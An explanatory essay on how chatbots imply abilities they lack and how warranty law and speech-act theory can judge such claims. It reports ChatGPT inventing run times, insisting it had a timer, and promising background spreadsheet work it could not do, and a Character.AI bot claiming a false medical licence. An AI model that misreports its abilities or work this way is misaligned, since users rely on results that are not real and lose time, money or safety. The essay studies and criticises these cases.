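# How language models imply abilities they do not have, and how to measure and correct it

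## What it means to imply an ability

A large language model is a program that continues text or speech, and an assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT is a language model trained to answer requests. People decide which tasks to give an assistant mostly from its replies. An implied claim of ability is anything in a reply that gives a reasonable user grounds to believe the model can do a task, without stating that it can. A confident tone, polished formatting, or simply starting the task can give this impression. The model overclaims when the impression it gives suggests a higher chance of success than it actually has.

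### A timer that did not exist

The best-known case is from spring 2026. A TikTok creator known as Husk asked ChatGPT's voice mode to time him running a mile, then told it to stop after a few seconds. Landymore, in *Sam Altman Watches Awkwardly As He’s Shown Bizarre ChatGPT Issue*, reports that ChatGPT gave him a time of more than ten minutes and, when he objected, promised that it was the real time. When Husk told it that it could admit to not being able to time him, ChatGPT answered that it was doing its best.

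Laurie Segall, who hosts the podcast *Mostly Human*, showed the clip to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Altman called it a "known issue" and said that the voice model "doesn't have the tools to, like, start a timer". He guessed that a fix would take another year. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI acknowledges ChatGPT voice model cannot track time* (2026) covered the admission on 10 April. Husk then played Altman's remarks back to ChatGPT. According to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says It’ll Take Another Year*, ChatGPT replied that Altman meant other voice models and that it did have the ability. Husk asked it to time another mile and said almost at once that he had finished, and ChatGPT gave him a time of 7 minutes and 42 seconds.

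Husk knew what he was doing, but other people assumed the ability was real. A writer for TechRadar recommended using voice mode for timed drawer tidying, by asking it to start a timer and prompt a change of section every five minutes. Someone who follows that advice is no longer checking the time themselves. Husk could expose the fault only because nobody confuses a few seconds with ten minutes. A timer that ran three minutes late would probably go unnoticed.

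OpenAI has replaced the model, but it remains unclear whether the replacement can time a run. In May, OpenAI released a stronger voice model to outside developers (*Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API*, 2026). On 8 July it made a new model, GPT-Live, the default voice of ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) credits the new design with "a better sense of time" and the ability to call tools mid-conversation, but does not mention a timer. Husk tested GPT-Live the next day, but on spelling, not timing. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Just Can’t Beat This TikToker* reports that the model found two E's in "seventeen", which has four.

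An update, GPT-Live-1.1, followed on 15 October. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Voice* lists web search, memory and plugins (connections to other apps), among other things, as available to the new voice. Neither that page nor OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* from mid-August to the end of October mentions timers, though a plugin might supply one. No published test seems to show whether GPT-Live can time a run correctly. The older voice mode is still in the settings menu, listed as "Advanced", for people who need video or screen sharing, and it presumably still has no timer.

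### Work that stopped when the reply ended

A similar thing happened in writing. TechRadar's *I can’t actually keep working on a long, manual task like this* describes how the site's senior AI editor gave ChatGPT nine photographs of printed tables and asked for a spreadsheet. The tables had about 250 entries on early British black belts in Brazilian jiu-jitsu. ChatGPT laid out two methods and recommended doing the job itself, with "No mangled names. No missing dates." It wrote that its next message would contain a download link. An hour later, he asked how much longer it needed. It replied that it needed two to three hours and would assume six columns unless he objected.

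The next day there was still no spreadsheet. When questioned, ChatGPT said that it could work only while it was replying, and that its progress report had "implied I could keep working offline". The editor eventually got the tables one page at a time and assembled them himself.

In *ChatGPT promises to come back but never does*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, Andrew reports that GPT-4o broke the same promise on programming jobs. Others in the thread agree, and one claims more than a thousand instances. Nobody there counted the jobs that went well, so the thread is evidence that the failure recurred but not of its rate.

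The two cases share a mechanical cause. A model of this kind computes only while it is processing a message or producing a reply. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) explains that in OpenAI's earlier voice systems, the large model started only after a small separate program decided that the user had finished speaking. Nothing was counting between Husk's "start" and his "stop", and nothing was transcribing jiu-jitsu tables overnight, so the estimate of two to three hours did not describe any real process.

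Since then OpenAI has built products in which the promise can be true. ChatGPT gained a fuller system of reminders and scheduled tasks in June 2026 (Sood, 2026, *ChatGPT just got a feature you'll actually use every day*). *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT Voice so you can have ongoing conversations* (Forlini, 2026) describes a desktop version, launched in July, in which software agents finish tasks in the background while the user keeps talking. In late September the company introduced "dots", agents that keep working between conversations. So "I'll keep working on this" is now accurate in one part of ChatGPT and may be false in another. To judge an implied claim, a reader has to know which model wrote the reply, which product it came from, and which tools that product had.

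### Tone, formatting and readiness to attempt

Three invented replies to Husk's request imply an ability in different ways. "Ten minutes twelve, no doubt about it" does so through its tone, "Splits 2:31, 2:34, 2:35, 2:32. Total 10:12" through its formatting, and "Ready, set, go!" through its readiness to attempt the task.

None of them mentions a timer. The certainty of "no doubt about it" gives the listener reason to think that the number has some basis. Quarter-mile splits look like the output of an instrument, because people who are guessing do not usually give a time for each quarter mile. "Ready, set, go!" asserts nothing, so nobody could call it false, but a runner who hears it sets off believing that a clock is running.

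It is useful to distinguish the channels because correcting one can leave the others unchanged. In "I may be a second or two out, but go!", the hedge (a word or phrase that signals doubt) makes the tone less confident but doesn't change the readiness. If anything, it strengthens the suggestion that the model can keep time, since only someone with a clock would worry about a second or two. In the spreadsheet case, readiness probably did most of the harm, because the remark about six columns reads like a question from somebody halfway through the work.

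The tone of a voice product also depends partly on its settings. OpenAI's help page describes one voice, Ember, as "Confident and optimistic" and another, Spruce, as "Calm and affirming". The user picks a voice before there is a task, so how confident the voice sounds doesn't indicate whether the task will succeed.

### Explicit claims, wrong answers and lies

By his second video, Husk had got the model to make an explicit claim, which The Mary Sue transcribes as "I definitely have a timer capability" (Gizmodo has "time capability"). Anyone with a list of the product's tools can check that claim. The first video is harder to judge because the model mostly just accepted the job. To call that a claim, one has to say what a reasonable listener would infer from it. Commercial law has long applied this sort of judgment to sellers through the warranty of fitness, an unspoken promise that goods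 suit the buyer's particular purpose.

A claim about an answer also differs from a claim about an ability. If Husk had really run a mile in ten minutes, the model's answer of "ten minutes" would have been right, but "I timed you" would still have implied an ability the model lacked. Checking answers one by one will therefore miss an overclaim that comes with a lucky guess. A single wrong answer, such as GPT-Live's miscount of the E's in "seventeen", also shows very little about how often the model miscounts letters. Measuring that requires a success rate, which is the share of attempts at a task that the model completes correctly.

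The videos do not establish that ChatGPT lied in the ordinary sense, which requires a speaker to believe one thing and assert another in order to mislead. Husk told ChatGPT that either it or Altman must be lying, and it denied that either was. Landymore uses the word "gaslight" for its behaviour, and one user in the forum thread calls it a fraud. TechRadar's editor suspects a built-in urge to be helpful, but that is also a guess about motive. ChatGPT's eventual confession about the spreadsheet does not settle the question, because the same process produced both the confession, given to an annoyed user, and the earlier estimate of two to three hours. In the timer case, similar pressure led to more denials.

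Intent matters when choosing a remedy. A model that has the information that it lacks a timer, but implies that it has one, needs different treatment from a model that never had that information. But in both cases, a user who hears "go" forms the same false belief that the model is timing them, and that belief is what makes the response an overclaim.

### Why an assistant may not know its own tools

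Developers train an assistant in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. It picks up facts, and also the manner of the people who wrote the text, who mostly had bodies and could check the time. In the second stage, people or other models compare its replies, or an automatic check scores them, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. Automatic checks work best where success is easy to verify. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gives this as one reason why models have improved so fast at programming, where code either passes its tests or fails them.

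Neither stage determines which product the model will be used in. A tool is software outside the model, such as a clock or a search engine. The model writes a request in an agreed format, the surrounding application runs the tool, and the result comes back as more input. Usually the model can tell which tools it has only because the application describes them in the conversation. Developers who build on the model also choose its tools. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) describes the model as passing actions to whatever models and tools it is paired with. Uberti and Malkani present this separation as an advantage of GPT-Live because applications can change their tools and policies without disturbing the part that carries the speech.

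So the same trained model can have a timer in one app and not in another. If the description doesn't mention timers, the model produces whatever its training made likely, and phone assistants have been setting timers for years. This is the most plausible reading of Husk's videos, but it is an inference, because Altman explained only why the timer was missing, not why the model kept generating claims that it had one.

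The voice model's age probably made things worse. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, noted in April 2026 that voice mode gave April 2024 as its knowledge cutoff, and that it was much older and weaker than the models behind ChatGPT's text products. He thought few people realised this, because it feels as though the AI you can talk to should be the smartest one. Even before voice mode spoke, users who had seen the text version do impressive things expected the same from a weaker model with the same name.

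### Overclaiming, underclaiming and self-knowledge

When a model takes on a task, its success rate can be compared with two other probabilities. Its self-estimate is the probability of success it gives when asked about its own attempt, and its conveyed confidence is the probability of success that users assign after reading its reply. If a model completes 60 out of 100 tasks of some kind, it overclaims when its replies lead users to expect success nine times in ten and underclaims when they lead users to expect three in ten. It also underclaims when it refuses a task it could have done. For Husk's timer, the success rate was zero apart from lucky guesses, but a trusting listener would have thought success nearly certain.

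Any crude fix risks making models deny abilities they do have. If OpenAI had responded to the spreadsheet affair by training all its models to say that they can't work in the background, the denial would have been right in an ordinary chat but wrong from a dot, whose whole purpose is to work in the background. Refusals can also confuse the matter by presenting a lack of permission as a lack of ability. One user in the forum thread complains that ChatGPT would not help him analyse figures on military suicide, saying it "can't do that" because of some rule.

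A model's ability to predict its own success has two parts, calibration and discrimination, which statisticians measure with separate formulas. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to successes than to failures. A model that attempts ten tasks, completes six, and gives its chance of success as 60% before each one is perfectly calibrated. But its estimates are the same for successes and failures, so they don't help a user decide which of the ten tasks to give it. Suppose a second model also completes six of the ten, but gives 95% before each success and 70% before each failure. It discriminates perfectly, and a user who accepted only the tasks marked 95% would get only successes. It is still poorly calibrated, because its estimates average 85% when it completes only 60% of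 the tasks, and the tasks it marks 70% never succeed.

An assistant that gave itself a 60% chance of success on every task, including timing a run, could pass a calibration test on a mixed set of tasks if it succeeded at 60% of them. It could still lead a runner to rely on a timer it can't run.

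## What warranty law says about unspoken promises of fitness

The warranty of fitness dates from the early nineteenth century. It developed after the English judge Lord Ellenborough established the related warranty of merchantability in 1815, according to Corman's *Implied Sales Warranty of Fitness For Particular Purpose*. The modern American rule is section 2-315 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model statute on commercial dealings that nearly every state has enacted.

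### What section 2-315 requires

Under the District of Columbia's version, D.C. Code *§ 28:2-315* (1963), the warranty arises if, when the two sides make their contract, the seller has reason to know the buyer's particular purpose and that the buyer is relying on the seller's "skill or judgment" to choose or supply something suitable. The seller doesn't have to intend a promise or say anything about suitability.

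A particular purpose is a use specific to the buyer. In the drafters' example, a seller knows that a customer chose a pair of shoes for climbing mountains. If the soles slip on rock, the seller is in breach even if the shoes are fine for walking on ordinary ground.

"Reason to know" is an objective test. The buyer does not have to state his purpose, or say that he is relying on the seller, if the circumstances would make both clear to someone in the seller's position. Whether the circumstances made them clear is a question of fact in each sale.

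A buyer gets a warranty of fitness only if he actually relies on the seller's skill or judgment. A buyer who insists on a particular brand is relying on his own judgment, so he gets no such warranty. But the warranty can still cover a branded product if the seller recommended that brand for the job. The seller is usually a merchant, since merchants tend to have the relevant skill, but *Sales and Leases*, a study outline for law students, notes that this warranty can bind other sellers too.

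### A sawmill and the wrong oil

One of the best-known cases, *Lewis v. Mobil Oil Corporation*, decided by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit in 1971, arose from a sale of hydraulic oil. Paul Lewis ran a sawmill in Cove, Arkansas, and converted it to hydraulic power in 1964. He asked Frank Rowe, the local Mobil dealer, for the proper fluid. Rowe asked what kind of system it was, and Lewis told him the type of pump. Neither man knew what oil the system needed, so Rowe asked a superior at Mobil, who recommended Ambrex 810, a mineral oil with no additives.

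Within days the oil was foaming and overheating. The system broke down after about six months, and over the next two years Lewis went through six new pumps. He asked Rowe several times to make sure it was the right oil, and Rowe kept supplying Ambrex 810. In May 1967 a Mobil engineer visited the mill and helped switch the machinery to an oil with additives, mainly one to prevent foam. The machinery then ran properly until the trial, about two and a half years later.

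The court held that Mobil had given a warranty of fitness and broken it. Rowe had visited the mill during the conversion, and he knew that Lewis had no idea which oil to use. Mobil objected that Lewis had never asked for additives and hadn't provided enough information to show that he needed them. The judges replied that if Mobil needed more information, it should have got it before recommending anything. (People who complain about a chatbot often hear a version of Mobil's argument, which is that they should have written a better prompt.)

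Mobil's experts testified that fresh samples of Ambrex 810 did at least as well as an oil with additives in standard laboratory tests of foaming and air release. An expert for Lewis answered that the plain oil changes chemically with use in a machine, so the tests didn't show how it would perform in a mill. The jury believed Lewis's side, and the appeal court let that finding stand.

The judges held that Mobil owed Lewis the profits he lost while using Ambrex 810, as well as the cost of his repairs and the extra oil. But they ordered a new trial on damages because the jury's award of $89,250 included more lost profit than the evidence supported.

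### Merchantability and express warranty

Mobil argued that nobody had shown Ambrex 810 oil to be unfit for hydraulic systems in general, so Lewis had at most a warranty of merchantability and no proof that Mobil had breached it. Section 2-314 of the UCC creates that warranty, which requires, among other things, that goods be fit for their ordinary purposes. It comes with any sale by a merchant who deals in goods of that kind, unless the seller excludes it. It applies even if the buyer mentioned no purpose and relied on no one's advice. Because the court found a warranty of fitness, it did not need to decide whether Mobil had also breached the warranty of merchantability.

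Under section 2-313, a seller creates an express warranty by stating a fact or making a promise about the goods, describing them, or showing a sample, so long as this becomes part of the basis of the bargain. The seller need not use the word "guarantee". If Rowe had told Lewis that Ambrex 810 contained a defoaming additive, he would have given a false express warranty. A court would probably have treated a claim that it was the finest oil in Arkansas as sales talk, since opinion or praise alone creates no warranty.

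ChatGPT's claim that it "definitely" had a timer resembles an express warranty. Acting as if it had started timing a run, without mentioning a timer, is closer to the situation that section 2-315 addresses. Merchantability is harder to apply to an assistant because people ask the same one for recipes, contracts and computer code, so its ordinary purposes are unclear. An assistant could also do most of what people ordinarily ask and still be unable to time a run.

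### How sellers exclude these warranties

Under section 2-316, a seller can exclude the warranty of fitness with a conspicuous written disclaimer, meaning one that a reasonable person ought to notice. To exclude merchantability, the seller must normally use that word. Phrases such as "as is" or "with all faults" remove both warranties unless the circumstances indicate otherwise. A buyer who examined the goods before buying, or refused to, gets no implied warranty against defects that an examination should have revealed. Express warranties are much harder to disclaim. If a seller's specific promise conflicts with a disclaimer in the small print, and a court can't reasonably reconcile the two, the disclaimer has no effect.

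Consumer law sometimes limits these exclusions. Under the federal Magnuson-Moss Warranty Act of 1975, a company that gives a written warranty on a consumer product can't disclaim the implied warranties, although it can sometimes limit how long they last. The Act covers only tangible property. Massachusetts courts go further and will not enforce such exclusions in ordinary sales of consumer goods, whether or not there is a written warranty.

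Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015 has a chapter on digital content, which includes software, music and games. Section 34 requires the content to be of satisfactory quality. Section 35 requires it to be fit for any particular purpose that the consumer made known to the trader before the contract, "expressly or by implication", unless the consumer did not rely on the trader's skill or judgment or it would have been unreasonable to do so. This is close to the American test, but under section 47 the trader cannot contract out of it. An "as is" clause would exclude the implied warranty in most American states, but it does not remove these protections from a British consumer who has paid for digital content.

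### Whether the doctrine reaches chatbots

Raji, Kumar and colleagues proposed warranty law as one remedy for AI that does not work in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022). Drawing on 283 reported failures from 2012 to 2021, they argued that scholars and policymakers too often assume a system works and go straight to asking whether it is fair or too powerful. They believed that AI that does not work will breach the warranties of both merchantability and fitness, but that claim is too confident for a chatbot.

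The warranty applies to goods, which the UCC defines as movable things. American courts have often treated packaged software as goods, as in *Advent Systems v. Unisys* (1991). But someone who opens ChatGPT gets access to a model running on computers elsewhere, not a copy of it, and that access looks more like a service. The N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code's *Implied Warranty of Fitness for Particular Purpose* gives people who lease goods almost the same protection as buyers, so the user wouldn't have to own anything, but there would still have to be goods. A smart speaker that failed to keep time would be an easier case, since the customer buys the speaker.

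An implied warranty also requires a sale, and a sale has a price. Most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing for it. The British chapter on digital content has the same gap, because it generally protects consumers who have paid for the content or for something that came with it. The European Union's 2019 directive on digital content and services partly closes the gap by also covering consumers who provide personal data instead of money.

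Timing may be the most awkward problem. Section 2-315 depends on what the seller had reason to know when the parties made the contract, and Lewis told Rowe what the oil was for before buying it. A ChatGPT subscriber agrees to the terms once, perhaps a year before asking it to time a run, when OpenAI has no idea that this customer will ever want a timer. A court could avoid this problem by treating each request as a new transaction, or each monthly renewal as a new contract, but neither fits a flat subscription well. This is an objection to using the statute in a lawsuit. The statute's questions are just as useful for judging a reply, because the model already has the request when it answers.

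The December 2024 version of OpenAI's US terms of use provides its services "as is" and disclaims, in capital letters, any warranty of "fitness for a particular purpose". It also caps the company's liability at the greater of $100 or what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. If the UCC applied at all, this wording would probably defeat an implied warranty in most states. It would have less effect on an express warranty, so a court might still have to decide whether a statement by the model counts as a promise by the company.

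Responsibility for what a language model implies it can do depends on who the seller is. Suppose a company builds a running app on OpenAI's voice model, and the app tells a runner "go" although it has no timer. The runner's contract is with the app company, which also decided which tools to connect. In Lewis v. Mobil Oil, Rowe was a local dealer, and Mobil was responsible for his dealings with Lewis because it didn't dispute his authority to represent it. A language model isn't a person and can't be anyone's agent in that legal sense. It is simpler to treat its replies as statements by the company that offered it to the customer, roughly as a Canadian tribunal did in 2024.

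If a claim did succeed, the buyer could recover more than roughly the value of the sale, which is the limit Raji and colleagues describe. Lewis's award was not limited to that amount, and the UCC allows a buyer to recover for foreseeable losses and for injuries that the breach caused, unless the contract validly limits them. With a $100 cap, however, the difference may not matter much.

The proposal seems to have had little effect so far. It is hard to find any ruling that applies an implied warranty of fitness to a chatbot's replies, though trial courts resolve many claims in orders that few people read. Most prominent cases have relied on other areas of law, several of which don't require goods or a price.

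### Cases about wrong information and physical harm

The Canadian decision is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website told Moffatt that travellers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already flown. The chatbot linked to the airline's bereavement page, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

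Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation. That claim requires a duty of care, an inaccurate or misleading statement that the defendant made carelessly, reasonable reliance on it, and a resulting loss. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told people. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. He also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages.

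The Air Canada decision supports holding companies to what their chatbots tell people, but it comes from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts. The chatbot also misstated a refund policy; it didn't mislead anyone about its own abilities. The airline didn't explain what kind of program the chatbot was, so it may not have been a language model.

Product liability law, which compensates people injured by defective products, has moved further. In 2022, Raji and colleagues wrote that defective software had never led to a product liability verdict. Three years later, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which Megan Garcia blames the company's chatbot app, Character.AI, for her son's suicide. The company argued that the app was a service. The judge held that it was a product, but only for claims about defects in its design, such as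 the failure to check users' ages, and not for claims about the ideas or expressions in the conversations.

McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) see the ruling as part of a shift by courts towards treating claims against AI platforms like claims about other products. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes judges asking whether a particular feature works like a component or safety mechanism that the law already covers, rather than whether software in general is a product. But the judge in *Garcia* had to take the mother's allegations as true at that stage, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any trial.

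The ruling would also be an uncertain guide to a case about an implied ability. A voice model's statement "I'm timing you" is expression, which the judge left outside her holding, but letting the model accept timing requests without connecting it to a clock looks like a design choice. A company defending such a case would surely stress the expression. Google made a similar argument in May, in a suit a father brought over his son's suicide, when it said that a chatbot's changing output isn't a suitable target for product liability (Mealey's, 2026, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*).

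Other suits from the past year or so also concern harm or bad advice. In a suit covered by Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a pastor alleges that inaccurate medical advice led him to delay care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism. In another, covered by Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*, the Texas attorney general alleges that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children. A court could decide either case without considering what ChatGPT had implied about its own abilities, although a patient presumably delays care only if the advice seems competent.

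### Cases about claims of ability

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has the rule closest to the subject. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive practices. The agency treats a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably about something that matters to their decision. Raji and colleagues explain that the agency does not have to show that the company meant to deceive or that anyone was deceived. The misleading claim can also be implied, and one of their examples is a design that suggests a function the product lacks. A voice assistant that agrees to time something but has no timer fits that description well.

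The FTC's AI cases so far have mostly concerned advertising. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The agency alleged that the company had never tested whether the service's output matched the work of a human lawyer, and had employed no lawyers to assess its quality. An order made final in February 2025 required DoNotPay to pay $193,000, notify past subscribers, and stop claiming that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

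A second order, against a company named Workado, concerned a tool for detecting AI-written text that was advertised as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's complaint in April 2025, the tool was only 53% accurate on general-purpose text in independent testing, little better than chance. Both companies made their claims explicitly in their own marketing. The FTC doesn't appear to have brought a case over an ability that a model implied in conversation, though its rule would allow one.

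California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, directly regulates what AI systems imply in health care. A system's developers and deployers may not use terms or phrases that indicate or imply that a licensed human professional is providing the care or advice. The ban covers the system's "functionality" as well as its advertising, so it can reach the system's replies. But it prohibits only a false impression of a licence, and a licence is only indirect evidence of ability. The ban applies however accurate a chatbot is, and one that usually gave wrong diagnoses could comply by making clear that it was a machine.

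At least one lawsuit rests on similar grounds. CBS News reports a claim that ChatGPT violated California law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health (*ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*).

Pennsylvania has sued over a claim that a chatbot stated outright. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), filed on 1 May against Character Technologies, describes an investigator's conversation with "Emilie", a Character.AI character labelled as a doctor of psychiatry. He told it he felt sad and empty. When he asked whether it could assess him for medication, it replied, "Well technically, I could. It's within my remit as a Doctor." It then told him it was licensed in Pennsylvania and gave an invalid licence number. By mid-April, users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times.

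Emilie claimed both an ability, by offering to assess him, and a status, by claiming a licence. The state's case rests on the unlicensed practice of medicine, so the state doesn't need to prove that Emilie would have assessed patients badly or that anyone was injured. No decision seems to have appeared yet.

Emilie wasn't unusual. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors* (White, 2026) reports that characters on five other sites gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers when a journalist prompted them. In some of these tests, the journalist had written the description making the character a doctor. A user who writes such a description knows the doctor is fictional and would have trouble showing reasonable reliance under warranty law. A user who finds a ready-made "doctor of psychiatry" by searching has a better argument.

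*Garcia* touched on the same question. The mother's complaint described characters with labels such as "Psychologist" and "Therapist", but the judge noted that she had never specifically alleged that her son believed those characters held licences. The judge let a claim of deceptive practices go ahead because the son allegedly believed that the characters were real.

Some states ban AI therapy chatbots regardless of how well a chatbot performs or what it states or implies about its abilities. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada.

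The largest recent group of cases includes a broader claim about ability, although it isn't the main one. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in separate but coordinated actions. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the primary charge as unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. The states also argue that the company falsely presents ChatGPT as generally "trustworthy and reliable". To rule on that argument, a court might have to compare ChatGPT's actual reliability with what OpenAI led people to expect. It could also dismiss the phrase as sales talk, as it might dismiss a seller's claim to have the finest oil in Arkansas.

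## How to decide what a response claims

Three questions adapted from the warranty of fitness help determine what a single reply implies. Did the user make a purpose plain? Did the model have reason to see that the user was relying on its judgment? Did it go ahead without qualifying its reply? If all three answers are yes, the reply implies that the model can do the task well enough for that purpose. Whether it actually can depends on its success rate.

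### Purpose, reliance and qualification

A user's purpose is plain if a competent person reading the same conversation would see what the user meant to do with the answer. "Is this a normal lease?" could come from a tenant, a law student or a novelist. If the user adds "I'm signing at five", they are probably a tenant deciding whether to sign.

Whether a model has "reason to see" something can be judged from its input, which includes the conversation, the application's instructions and sometimes notes from earlier chats. If a user mentioned a nut allergy on Monday and asks for a cake recipe on Friday, a model with access to Monday's chat has reason to see that the cake must be free of nuts. OpenAI gave this kind of evidence more weight in October 2026, when it revised its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. The revision added guidance on using memories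 and past conversations to work out what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

Sometimes the input reveals very little. OpenAI (2025) noted in an earlier version of the Spec that a model running inside another company's software can't tell whether anyone besides the developer will see its output, though the company that built the software usually can. In such cases it makes sense to judge the reply by the model's input and, separately, the product by what the company knew.

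Users rely on the model most when they can't check the result or have left the choice of method to the model. A user who dictates the method, like a buyer who insists on a brand, relies on their own judgment for that choice but still relies on the model to carry out the method properly.

A qualification counts only if it concerns the task at hand and reaches the user before they act. Opening forty lines of confident legal advice with "I'm not a lawyer, but" does little, because it describes the speaker's status without identifying which lines might be wrong.

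### A casual question, a contract and an alarm

Suppose someone watching a film asks how old the lead actor is, purely out of curiosity, and the model answers "54". The reply implies that the model usually gets such questions right, which is closer to a warranty of merchantability than to one of fitness for a particular purpose. If the actor is 56, the model has made a mistake, but one mistake doesn't show that it overclaimed.

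Suppose a freelance illustrator pastes in a nine-page contract, explains that the client wants it back tonight, and asks whether it is all right to sign. The model returns a table of clauses with a tick beside each, and "Standard terms throughout. You're good to go." She probably can't judge the contract herself, or she wouldn't have asked. In that context, the reply implies that the model can find the terms in a contract like this that would hurt an illustrator, but not that it can predict whether the client will pay.

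A better reply might say that the payment and cancellation terms look usual, but that the model can't tell whether clause 7, which hands over the copyright in her sketches, is normal in her trade. It would add that she should ask someone before signing. This reply claims less and also tells her what to do next.

In the last case, a user about to take a nap asks the model to wake him at four because he has a train to catch. The model has no alarm, but it answers, "Sleep well!" This reply implies that the model will wake him, even though it mentions neither alarms nor four o'clock, and the user can't check anything while he is asleep. To avoid implying this, the model would have to say plainly that it can't wake him. The list of tools in the model's input should normally have shown that it had no alarm, but the reply makes the same claim with or without that list. Likewise, Mobil was liable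 even though its dealer, Rowe, had no idea that he was supplying the wrong oil.

A small change to the contract case makes it borderline. The illustrator says that her solicitor will read the contract on Monday, and asks for a quick first look. The model replies, "Looks solid!" One rater could say that she is relying on the solicitor, so the reply claims nothing. Another could say that a first look is useful only if it catches the worst problems. The reply probably claims only that the model can spot glaring faults. If the model often misses those, it has overclaimed, but missing a subtle fault would not count against it.

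If the user then writes that she'll cancel the solicitor, and the model answers "Happy to help!", the limited claim becomes a full one, although the new reply has no legal content. Raters therefore need to see the whole conversation. They should also record separate answers about purpose, reliance and qualification, because raters who disagree about the verdict may disagree only about reliance.

### Searle on promises and Grice on implication

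The philosopher John Searle explained in *Speech Acts* (1969) why accepting a task implies an ability. In his account, a speaker who sincerely promises to do something must intend to do it. Searle considered adding that the speaker must believe the act is possible, but left this out as redundant because he thought anyone who intends to do something already believes he can.

An insincere promise is still a promise. Searle allowed for this by requiring only that the speaker take responsibility for intending to do what he promises. Someone who says "I'll wake you at four" therefore presents himself as believing that he can, even if he doesn't believe it. This is why "I'll wake you at four, but I have no way of doing it" sounds absurd.

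Paul Grice's work is more useful for "Sleep well!", which isn't a promise. In *Logic and Conversation*, a 1967 lecture published in 1975, he argued that people talk on the assumption that the other person is cooperating. Cooperation includes giving as much information as the exchange requires, having evidence for what one says, and staying relevant. In one of his examples, a driver says he is out of petrol and a passer-by tells him there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by hasn't said the garage is open, but the remark would be pointless if he thought it was shut, so the driver infers that it is probably open. Grice called this kind of inference an implicature.

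The same reasoning applies to the nap. The user asked the assistant to wake him, and it wished him a good sleep. Whether it can wake him is the most important thing about the request, and a cooperative partner who couldn't would have said so. The user therefore infers that the assistant can wake him.

Grice also observed that a speaker can cancel an implicature without contradicting himself, as in "There's a garage round the corner, but it may be shut." Raters can use this to separate implied claims from explicit ones. "Sleep well, but set an alarm, because I can't wake you" is consistent, so "Sleep well" only implied that the model could wake the user. "I've set your alarm, but I can't set alarms" is a contradiction, because the ability to set alarms is part of what the model stated. Context can also cancel an implicature. If the user has asked the model to play a ship's captain, "Full speed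 ahead" doesn't imply that the model can control a ship.

This account fits readiness to attempt a task better than it fits tone or formatting. When a model prints quarter-mile splits, the reader takes them as a sign of measurement, much as a doctor takes spots as a sign of measles, without reasoning about why a cooperative speaker would choose them. Grice had separated that kind of meaning from the conversational kind in an earlier paper, *Meaning* (1957). Spots are good evidence of measles because measles causes them, but a language model can easily produce splits without a stopwatch, so its splits are poor evidence that anything was measured.

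### Where the comparison with a seller strains

Searle would have objected to calling any chatbot output a promise. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he argued that running a program is never enough for understanding, and a system that understands nothing can't intend to do what it says it will do. Grice's theory also requires a speaker who expects the listener to work out the implicature. Philosophers still disagree about whether language models have anything like beliefs or intentions.

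Warranty law avoids this dispute because it depends on what the other party could reasonably conclude. A lift with a button for the ninth floor gives visitors reason to believe it goes there, even though the lift has no beliefs. A person chose to fit the button, whereas nobody at OpenAI wrote "Sleep well!" That difference is a good reason not to call the reply a lie, but a weaker reason to deny that it implies anything, because the company trained the model, offered it to the public as something to talk to, and gave users few better ways of finding out what it can do.

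The model is also not the seller. It has no money or reputation of its own to lose, so the pressures that keep a shopkeeper honest act only on the company. This affects who should pay and who should fix the fault, but not what the person taking a nap has grounds to believe.

A "reasonable" user is harder to define, because what such a user expects depends on experience, and bad replies lower those expectations. After his first video, Husk had no grounds to believe that voice mode could time him, so by a strict reading its later offers did not imply to him that it could. If everyone had seen the video, the model could have kept saying "go" without overclaiming. The simplest remedy is to define the user in advance, for instance as an adult who uses the product regularly but has never tested it on this task, and to judge every version of the model by that user's expectations.

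The comparison is weakest when both sides treat the attempt as an experiment. Many people give a model a task to find out whether the model can do it. A programmer who writes "have a go at this bug, I'll run the tests" isn't relying on the model's judgment the way Lewis relied on Mobil's, so by starting, the model implies only that the attempt is worth a few minutes.

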